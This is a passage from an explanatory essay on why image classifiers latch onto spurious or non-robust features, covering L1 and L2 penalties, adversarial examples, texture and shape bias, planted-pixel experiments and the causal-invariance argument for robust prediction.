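which is the old result, rotated. The same holds at every later step, and the prediction for a rotated test image is (Uw)ᵀ(Ux) = wᵀx, exactly as before. Independent normal starting weights have the same distribution after any rotation, so on average the learner does equally well whether it receives the pixels or the mixtures. Li and colleagues extend the argument to fully connected networks of any depth by applying it to each unit in the first layer. Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, keeps the symmetry under shuffling but loses the symmetry under rotation.

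Neither symmetry covers changes of scale. Multiplying one pixel's values by ten would make its weight change ten times as fast and give each change ten times the effect on the sum. At the other extreme, a pixel that is 0 in every training image never affects the sum, so training without a penalty on large weights leaves its weight at the random starting value. If that pixel is nonzero in a new image, the network's response to it is arbitrary.

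### The cost of irrelevant pixels

A learner that starts by treating all inputs as equally informative can need many examples when only a few inputs matter. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged, or leaves their distribution unchanged if the learner is random. Fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights are rotationally invariant. Ng proved that for any such learner there is a task in which the label depends only on whether one of the n inputs exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to n.

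Rotating the inputs turns the rule "use input 1" into "use this particular mixture of all the inputs". Both rules are equally hard for a rotationally invariant learner, which needs many examples to single out one mixture among all the possible ones.

In a 1,000-pixel version of an example from Li and colleagues, each image is grey except for one pixel, which is either white or black, and the label is that pixel's colour. Grey has the value 0, white +1 and black −1. After 500 training images, at least 500 pixels have always been grey. Swapping white and black at one of those pixels would leave the training set unchanged, so the trained network is as likely to answer "white" for a white spot there as for a black one. It is therefore right half of the time on such pixels, and its overall error rate is at least 25%, whereas a person would learn the rule after a few images.

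A different penalty on the weights can remove much of this disadvantage. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares stays at 1, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41. Unlike the L2 penalty, the L1 penalty therefore favours rules that use few of the original inputs.

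Ng proved that if a few of n inputs are enough for good predictions, the number of examples that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, needs with an L1 penalty grows only with the logarithm of n. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Moving from the digit to the photograph multiplies a requirement proportional to n by 192, but one proportional to log n by only about 1.8.

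Ng also compared the penalties on artificial data with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. As he added irrelevant inputs, the error rate quickly approached 50% with the L2 penalty but stayed low with the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty was also clearly better when three inputs were relevant.

The theorem is about the worst case, and photographs are rarely the worst case. Thousands of pixels in a picture of a cow carry some information about the label, and many different sets of pixels would predict it about equally well. The classifier's problem is choosing among these sets, rather than finding a single relevant pixel among 150,528 numbers.

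### Weight splitting

If k inputs are always identical, a linear classifier that needs a combined weight of W on them can divide it among them in any way without changing its predictions on the training data. The L2 penalty is smallest when each input gets W/k, because the sum of squares is then W²/k, compared with W² if one input gets everything. Ordinary gradient descent has much the same effect without a penalty. Identical inputs receive identical updates, so if their weights start near zero, they end up nearly equal.

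The L1 penalty is W for every division that uses no negative weights, so it does not determine which of them is chosen. Both effects are familiar to geneticists, who often work with many correlated predictors. *Modelling of the breadth of expression from promoter architectures* notes that ridge regression, which uses an L2 penalty, makes the weights of correlated variables more similar. According to *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, the lasso, which uses an L1 penalty, arbitrarily picks one of several highly correlated predictors and ignores the rest. Neither method uses information about which variables cause which others.

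When the weight is split evenly across pixels, the classifier labels a picture of a cow or a camel according to whichever fills more of it, the animal or the ground. In a 100-pixel picture, for example, the ground might fill 80 pixels and the animal 20. Each ground pixel is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and each animal pixel is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. If all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the 100 pixels in each training picture have the same value, and each pixel gets a weight of 0.01. A cow on sand then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier calls it a camel. If the animal filled 60 pixels, the same cow would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the classifier would label it correctly.

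Real pictures are far less uniform than this. Even in the toy case, if the training set included one picture of a cow on sand, the solution with the smallest L2 norm that fits every picture would put a weight of 0.05 on each animal pixel and zero on each ground pixel. The equal split matters most when such pictures are absent, or so rare that training ends before the classifier has fitted them.

### Small changes to many pixels

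The way weight is spread also affects how easily someone can fool a classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The linear account of such examples, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, begins with a classifier that computes a score w·x. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most effective attack changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and so moves the score by

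ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the average size of a weight is m, this equals εmn. The attacker never changes any pixel by more than ε, but the effect on the score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels, n.

In an ordinary digital photograph, each colour value has 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. Suppose all 150,528 weights have the same size, about 0.0026, so that their squares add up to 1. Moving every value by one level in the worst direction shifts the score by about 1.5, while choosing each direction at random typically shifts it by only 0.004, because the changes mostly cancel. A person would see neither change, but the first shifts the score 388 times as much.

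Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction made the classifier more likely to err, and the error rate rose to 99%. People could still read the altered digits easily.

For deep networks, they used the slope of the training loss at each image to change every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the loss. On MNIST, with ε again at 0.25, one type of deep network misclassified 89.4% of the changed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of changed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

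The linear account is exact for linear classifiers but has met objections for deep ones. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. If the linear account were literally true of these networks, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account.

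The finding rules out exact linearity, but an attack needs only a slope that keeps roughly the same direction over a short distance, and the high error rates suggest that it often does. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers one of the rival explanations, although it describes the linear account as the generally accepted view at the time.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on adversarial examples, discusses another explanation for them, based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on each sphere. In high-dimensional spaces, a boundary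 can be slightly wrong in many directions and random tests will almost never reveal it.

A linear classifier is fragile when it relies on inputs that are individually weak, so that a change of ε in each one is larger than the signal it carries. A large number of pixels is not enough to make it fragile. If k identical inputs are all +1 or all −1 and their weights sum to W, the score is W or −W, and an attack that changes each input by ε moves the score by εW. Neither number depends on k, so a finer grid of identical pixels is no easier to attack.

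### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models this situation. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean with the same sign as y. With d = 10,000 and a mean of 0.03y, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time.

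Averaging the 10,000 weak features predicts the label much better than any one of them does. The average still has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Roughly 3,000 weak features are enough to equal the accuracy of the strong feature, x₁, and a classifier that uses all 10,000 without x₁ is much more accurate than one that uses x₁ alone.

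Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label. The weak features then have a mean of −0.03y, as if they came from the other class, and the accuracy of their average falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature x₁ is either 1 or −1, so the shift is too small to change its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₁ is still right 95% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift |
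|---|---|---|
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Without the shift, no other weighting of the weak features would be more accurate than equal weighting, since they are equally informative and their noise is independent. The best possible classifier also uses x₁, with about 49 times the weight of any one weak feature, which cuts the error rate from 0.13% to about 0.05%. But the 10,000 weak features together still outweigh x₁, and the shift reduces this classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. More training data would not help, because the classifier is already the best possible one for data without the shift.

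Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. An attacked example in which x₁ is right but the weak features now point the wrong way looks just like a natural example of the other class in which x₁ happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets the natural one right therefore gets the attacked one wrong. x₁ is wrong in only 5% of natural examples, but it is right in 95% of attacked ones. Because 95/5 is 19, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ can be right on at most 19δ of the attacked examples. With 99% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 19%.

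They also show that training on attacked examples leads a linear classifier to rely on x₁, which gives 95% accuracy on both unchanged and attacked examples, while ordinary training leads it to rely on the weak features. They found the same pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly related to the label, while training on attacked digits removed that weight. As they let an ordinary classifier use more of the weak pixels, its accuracy on unchanged digits rose and its robustness fell.

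An attacker who knows the label creates an extreme kind of distribution shift. If 10,000 features each moved up or down by 0.06 at random, their average would typically move by only 0.0006, and the classifier's predictions would barely change. But a single change in conditions can shift many pixels in the same direction. If a new camera raised all the weak features by 0.06 whatever the label, their average would be positive for nearly every image. The classifier would assign almost every image to the +1 class, and its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

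In the model, the strong feature is robust to small changes, but that doesn't make it causal. The model contains no causal arrows, and the pixels of a photograph are effects of the scene. The strong feature could be a green field that fills half the frame. Changing each pixel by 0.06 leaves the field green, and the field would match the label 95% of the time if 95% of the cows stood on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that relied on the field would withstand the attack but misclassify a cow on a beach. The fine texture of a cow's coat does come from the animal, but small changes to many pixels could erase it.

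### What convolution, patches, augmentation and pretraining add

Engineers rarely train plain fully connected networks on photographs. A convolutional network starts differently because it applies the same small filter everywhere. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, compared with 150,528 for a fully connected unit on the same photograph. Shuffling the pixels now does harm because it separates the neighbouring pixels that the filter combines. On the task with one white or black spot, a single filter that responds to brightness would work at every position, including those where no training image had a spot.

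Li and colleagues proved this advantage mathematically. In their main example, the inputs are random numbers, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A fully connected network with standard training needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a suitable convolutional network needs a fixed number, however many inputs there are. The gap comes entirely from inductive bias, because a wide enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional one can.

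They also ran an experiment that labelled each input by which of two colour channels was stronger overall. Small convolutional networks, with ten channels in each hidden layer, consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of units on random inputs and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Convolution doesn't treat every arrangement of pixels alike, but it treats positions even more alike than a fully connected layer does, because it applies the same filter at each one. There are small exceptions at the border. Without padding, a corner pixel falls within only one 3 by 3 window, while most interior pixels fall within nine. If the network then averages the filter's responses over the whole image, as many do, a meadow that covers 80% of the picture supplies about 80% of the responses, and nothing in the design marks them as background.

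Vision transformers, another common type of image classifier, cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and process each patch with the same parameters. A mechanism called attention then combines the patches, giving each a weight that depends on its content. Such a network can learn to ignore the ground, which a simple average cannot. But it learns what to ignore from the same labels, so if grass predicts the label "cow" as well as the cow does, attending to the grass lowers the training error just as much.

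Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured ones, with their labels unchanged. This makes the classifier less sensitive to the changes the engineer chose, so the choice matters. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to their training digits, the error rate on adversarial digits stayed between 86% and 91%. When they added adversarial digits instead, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on adversarial images can improve ordinary accuracy when data are scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowers it when data are plentiful.

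A commenter on Hobbhahn and Seiler's post argues that augmentation can do more than this. The commenter claims that DINO, a Facebook model that learns to represent an image the same way after random crops and similar changes, learns to attend to the objects in a scene as a result. That is plausible if a typical crop keeps the main object and loses parts of its surroundings. But a crop of a cow in a meadow nearly always contains grass too, so the model can also learn to attend to the grass. Pasting the cow onto a beach would separate it from the grass, but someone has to know beforehand which pixels are the cow.

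Pretraining changes the starting point most. The engineer takes a network that has already learned from another, usually larger, set of images and trains it further on the new task. This network doesn't start by treating most pixels as equally informative, because it already responds to patterns of many pixels, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that pretraining gave no significant protection against adversarial examples, but they used far smaller networks and datasets than engineers use now.

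The same problem can also arise with pretrained features in place of pixels. Suppose a pretrained network supplies 30 features that respond to the ground and 10 that respond to the animal, all on the same scale. If an engineer trains only a final linear layer with an L2 penalty, on pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the 40 features are again interchangeable. The ground features then get 75% of the weight, and a cow on sand scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the classifier labels it a camel.

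## Which features do image classifiers end up using?

If every cow in a test set stands on grass, high accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a classifier uses the cow or the grass. To find out, researchers make pictures in which two cues point to different labels, or they add a new cue and later remove it. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024. Many use ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks generally relied on whichever cues predicted the label most easily, including ones that people overlook or cannot see.

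### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. People and networks then sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and car. The researchers told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

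The usual measure is shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the image's shape nor its texture, and there can be many of these. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose the shape's label for 11.7% of the images and the texture's label for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

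Texture is a good cue on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that processes a picture only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate distant parts to each other. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. The researchers then redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On this Stylized-ImageNet, the patch network's top-five accuracy was 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

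Hermann and colleagues obtained a similar change without using paintings. Engineers usually train on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of a picture and often cut off the object's outline. With larger crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Networks also learned labels based on shape about as easily as labels based on texture. Convolutional networks can therefore use shape, and their texture bias comes mostly from the training data.

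Networks may still use a different kind of shape information than people do. Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, concluded that networks pick up short edges and how neighbouring edges relate, but not how the parts form a whole. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes a follow-up that rearranged the parts of silhouettes, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many local edges. A network that relies on a cat's ear could score well on shape bias without representing the cat's whole outline.

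The texture bias reported in 2018 is not a fixed property of image classifiers. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) cite earlier reports that shape bias rises as the training data grow, including one on a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. But they found that a ResNet-50 first trained on 100 million additional images had a shape bias of 21%, the same as the ordinary version. In a separate 2024 study, Gavrikov and others found that vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture in words, often favour shape more than the image networks inside them do.

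### Planted features

If the training data determine which features a network uses, a new cue that predicts the label perfectly should displace the old ones, however odd it is. Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, tested this by enlarging the CIFAR-10 photographs, which come in ten classes, to 224 by 224 pixels and recolouring one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour were the same throughout a class and differed between classes.

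The networks had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet. After training on the altered pictures, they classified new ones almost perfectly as long as the pixel was in its usual place. Accuracy dropped to zero when Malhotra and Bowers swapped the pixels between classes, and to about 10%, the level of chance, when they removed the pixel.

In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had a pixel that revealed the class. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the pictures themselves, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still relied on the pixel for those three. Malhotra and Bowers also trained a network first on normal CIFAR-10 pictures and then on pictures with the pixel. When tested without the pixel, it performed close to chance, even on classes it had recognised before.

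Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, varied the pixel's position and colour slightly within each class and found much the same result. They also replaced the network's first layer with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges. The network then relied far less on the pixel, although it performed worse overall. The filters are an inductive bias against isolated dots, but they would not stop a network from relying on a cue such as a green meadow.

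People would hardly notice a single pixel, so these experiments don't allow a fair comparison with human learning. In *Feature blindness* (2022; preprint 2021), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers used cues that people could see. The task was to sort figures made of coloured patches into five invented categories. The overall shape predicted the category, and so did a second cue: the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Twenty-five people learned each version. They then saw new figures, some with only one of the two cues.

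When the only cue was the patch, the segment or the size, people were right 20% to 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so they had learned only the shape. This hardly changed when a fifth of the training figures had no coherent shape, which made the second cue the better predictor. The colour of the whole figure was an exception. Of the 25 people, 13 relied on it, and 18 of 25 did when it predicted the category better than shape.

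ResNet-50 did the opposite. It favoured the second cue when both were equally predictive, and relied on it almost exclusively when it was more predictive. Pretraining the network on Stylized-ImageNet increased its use of shape, but it still switched to the second cue when that cue was more predictive, even with 49 of its 50 layers frozen.

People's preference for shape over the second cue seems to partly reflect how much they can extract and remember, rather than a judgement about causes. In another version of the task, where the figures had no consistent shape, people still stayed at chance with the colour of one segment or with the single patch, though they reached 98.7% accuracy with the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% with patch size. Telling a new group what kind of cue to look for, and giving them more time and a larger bonus, didn't help. The network learned all four cues.

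### Simplicity bias

The planted pixel displaced cues that the network could have used alongside it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which each of several features was enough to predict the label. A single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes. On the more complex features, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier had to change its answer four times as the feature's value increased. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs if it uses only that feature.

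After training, they randomised some features and measured how well the network still separated the classes, using AUC, the probability that the network scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, whereas randomising all the complex features together left it at 1.0. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features did not change it.

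The training objective helps to explain why one easy cue can displace the rest. A common loss for two classes is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct label. The strength with which an example pushes the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, which is about 75 times smaller. A simple cue tends to produce large margins early in training. If grass already gives every cow picture in the training set a margin of 5, those pictures do very little more to make the network learn the shape of a cow.

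Simplicity in this sense depends little on how many pixels a rule uses, so a classifier that prefers simple rules can still put weight on thousands of pixels. In the model from Tsipras and colleagues, the average of 10,000 weak features needs only one threshold, so it is as simple as a single pixel that is either black or white.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial pictures, such as a handwritten digit joined to a photograph, because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern classifiers. Networks trained on photographs may also retain information about a cue they don't use. Hermann and colleagues recovered more information about shape from the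 later layers of an ImageNet network than its answers reflected. Retraining only the last layer could make use of such information, but it might not have helped the network that forgot its CIFAR-10 classes.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that tiny changes to many pixels can make a network give a different answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these changes often alter patterns that really do predict the label.

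They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if its correlation with the label remains positive after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

In the model from Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features are useful but not robust, while the strong feature is both. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the pooled training data, so it favours useful features whether or not they are robust.

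To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only they could help:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as cat.
3. Change the pixels slightly, by too little for a person to notice, so that the network classifies the picture as a cat.
4. Label the picture "cat", and repeat the procedure for the whole training set.
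5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels.
6. Test the new network on normal photographs with their correct labels.

The new labels look random to people. A learner that used only the features people see would learn nothing from them and would classify about 10% of the normal photographs correctly. The new network did much better, so the changes that turned the dog into a "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

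Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which a fixed rule chose the new label, so that every dog might become a "cat". A network that relied on the visible features would learn to call dog shapes "cat" and would then misclassify normal dogs, so it could succeed only if the invisible features outweighed the visible ones. The new network again did better than chance. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from faint traces of visible cat features in the small changes.

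They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until a network trained on attacked examples represented it in nearly the same way as the photograph. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy on both normal and attacked test photographs. When they instead used an ordinary network to adjust the pictures, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. A network's fragility therefore depends partly on its training data, not only on its design or training method.

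Critics mainly reply that some adversarial examples are bugs. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool a network without using predictive features, and another network trained on them learns nothing that helps with normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also confirms that networks can learn from the seemingly mislabelled pictures, but it distinguishes attacks on predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses specific to one network's weights.

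Another objection is that, under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a feature could count as useful and non-robust if it merely combined a robust signal, such as the shape of a cat's ears, with meaningless noise that is easy to change. They agree, but point out that such features wouldn't explain their results. An attack on such a feature would change only the noise, and a new network couldn't learn to recognise real cats from noise.

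The experiment shows that the invisible patterns predict labels in new photographs from the same collection, but not where the patterns come from. They could reflect the fine structure of fur, or something about how people took, selected or compressed the pictures. Telling these explanations apart would require photographs from another environment, where the relation between the pattern and the animal might have changed.

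### Shape bias and robustness

A classifier that relies on shape, as people do, has not necessarily found the causal features and may not cope with a distribution shift. Early results did suggest that relying on shape helps. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures did better than an ordinary one on almost every kind of distortion they tried, except blurring. But training on thousands of painting styles may help for reasons unrelated to shape. Gavrikov and Keuper cite a later training method that raised shape bias without making networks more robust to common image corruptions.

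Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Across all 48, networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on photographs similar to the training set. Among the networks not trained on adversarial examples, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on images such as cartoons and sketches, and only moderately. Among those trained on adversarial examples, the networks that balanced shape and texture about equally were the most robust to attacks. The study doesn't rule out some causal effect of shape bias on robustness, but shape bias alone doesn't predict how well a network will generalise.

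Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that whether shape or texture is the better cue depends on the shift. They trained one ResNet-50 partly on pictures reduced to edges and similar outlines, and another partly on pictures cut into shuffled squares, which keep the texture but lose the overall shape. They tested both on 15 kinds of corruption. The table gives each model's average accuracy across all 15 and its accuracy on four of them.

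| Corruption | Shape-biased network | Texture-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 45.6% | 41.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Fog | 54.6% | 43.6% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |

The better cue also depends on the object. Networks that saw only shape distinguished artefacts with 71% accuracy, compared with 62% for networks that saw only texture. For animals, texture was better, with 74% against 69%. Zebras and horses, for example, have similar outlines, but only zebras have stripes.

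In causal terms, neither shape nor texture has a general advantage. A zebra's outline and stripes are both effects of its species, so both are anti-causal features. A change in the environment can disturb either one. Blurring distorts the outline, and painting a horse in brushstrokes removes the texture of its coat. Which cue is safer depends on which mechanism changes, so people's preference for one cue doesn't show that it is safer.

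Shape bias is only one way a network can resemble people. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 networks, most of them convolutional, on 105 tests, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to activity in the visual cortex. They attacked each network by changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in robustness under the weakest attack, and almost none under stronger ones. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better. Networks that process texture more like the visual cortex tended to be more robust, while those that recognise objects without their overall structure tended to be less robust. These are correlations across networks that differ in many other ways, so they don't show that making a network more human-like in these respects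 would make it more robust.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, can make a classifier rely less on the object in an image. Resistance to attack may therefore be a poor sign of causal features, even though one might expect a classifier that has learned to ignore fragile patterns to rely more on the object.

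Their theory starts with a linear model that predicts Y as θ·X. Some inputs are core features, which determine Y apart from noise, and the others are spurious features that merely correlate with them. Suppose that an attacker can change the inputs by a total distance of ε, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. The squared error under the worst attack is

(|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖₂)²

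Training on attacked examples therefore favours weights with a small sum of squares, as an L2 penalty does. If a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature, splitting the weight equally between them hardly changes the predictions but reduces the attack's effect by 29%. The trained classifier therefore splits its weight between the cow and the grass.

The result changes if the attacker has a separate limit for each input, as in the attacks by Goodfellow and colleagues. The sum of the absolute weights then replaces ‖θ‖₂, and sharing the weight between the core and spurious features doesn't help because it leaves that sum unchanged. A spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the core feature. If it varies three times as much, a weight of one third gives the same predictions, and the attack has only a third of the effect. A background that differs strongly between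 classes could be such a feature.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained networks, ten for each type of attack. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto backgrounds from pictures of either the same class or a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds shows how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against total-distance attacks had a larger drop than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against per-pixel attacks did. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of one ResNet-50 in the first group by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

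Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. They retrained only the last layer of each network. When a bird appeared on the wrong background, all ten networks trained against total-distance attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained against per-pixel attacks.

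Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal photographs, so a poor result elsewhere could reflect a weaker classifier overall. To check this, the researchers compared each network's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on two other test sets. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions but leaves objects in their usual settings, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the drop on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, where people photographed household objects in unusual positions and places, accuracy fell more than proportionally.

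Finally, they planted a spurious cue in CIFAR-10 by tinting most pictures from five of the classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. They then trained ordinary networks on these pictures. When the test pictures had the same tints, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack. So spurious features don't always make a classifier easier to attack. But the advantage depends on the tint still matching the class, and a new camera with a different colour balance could break that match.

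## Why should a predictor built on causes survive a change of distribution?

In the tinted pictures from Moayeri and colleagues, colour predicted the class only as long as someone kept applying the same tints. The link between a cause and its effect is more stable, because it lasts as long as the process that connects them, however much the causes vary. This is the argument for a causal predictor, which uses only the causes of its target. The argument has a short proof, but its assumptions often fail for photographs. The proof also guarantees only the smallest error in the worst case, not a small error in the cases that usually occur.

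### Why the mechanism stays the same

Let Y be the target and X_pa its direct causes. In a structural causal model,

Y := f(X_pa, U), with the noise U independent of X_pa

Suppose that a new environment e changes the distribution of the causes, or the equations of other variables, but leaves f and the distribution of U alone. For any value x of the causes,

P_e(Y ≤ y | X_pa = x) = P_e(f(x, U) ≤ y | X_pa = x) = P(f(x, U) ≤ y)

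The first step puts x into the equation for Y. The second drops the condition, because the causes are independent of U. The last expression does not depend on e, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every such environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

The result covers interventions on the causes of Y as well as on its effects. It fails if the environment changes the equation for Y. It can also fail if one of the direct causes is missing from the inputs. The missing cause then becomes part of U, and the second step no longer works if that cause correlates with the observed causes. Even if they are uncorrelated, a change in the missing cause's distribution changes the distribution of U.

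Predictions of Y from its effects have no such guarantee, and neither do predictions from an input that only shares a cause with Y. *Computational Causality and Learning from Partitioned Data* (Heinze-Deml, 2018) plots both cases, and in each an intervention on X changes the line that best predicts Y from X.

### An example with one cause and one effect

Suppose that X₁ measures a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ is a blood reading that responds to the illness:

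X₁ := N₁
Y := X₁ + N₂
X₂ := aY + N₃

The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient a describes how strongly the reading responds to the illness, and a new test kit could change it. In the training data, a = 1.

With a = 1, exposure and the blood reading are estimates of the illness with independent errors of equal size. The best predictor is therefore their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor uses X₁ alone and has a mean squared error of 1.

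For any other value of a, the average misses Y by

½[(1 − a)N₁ + (2 − a)N₂ − N₃]

so its mean squared error is ((1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1)/4. The table compares this with the causal predictor and with the best predictor for someone who knows the new value of a.

| a | Average of X₁ and X₂ | X₁ alone | Best predictor if a is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
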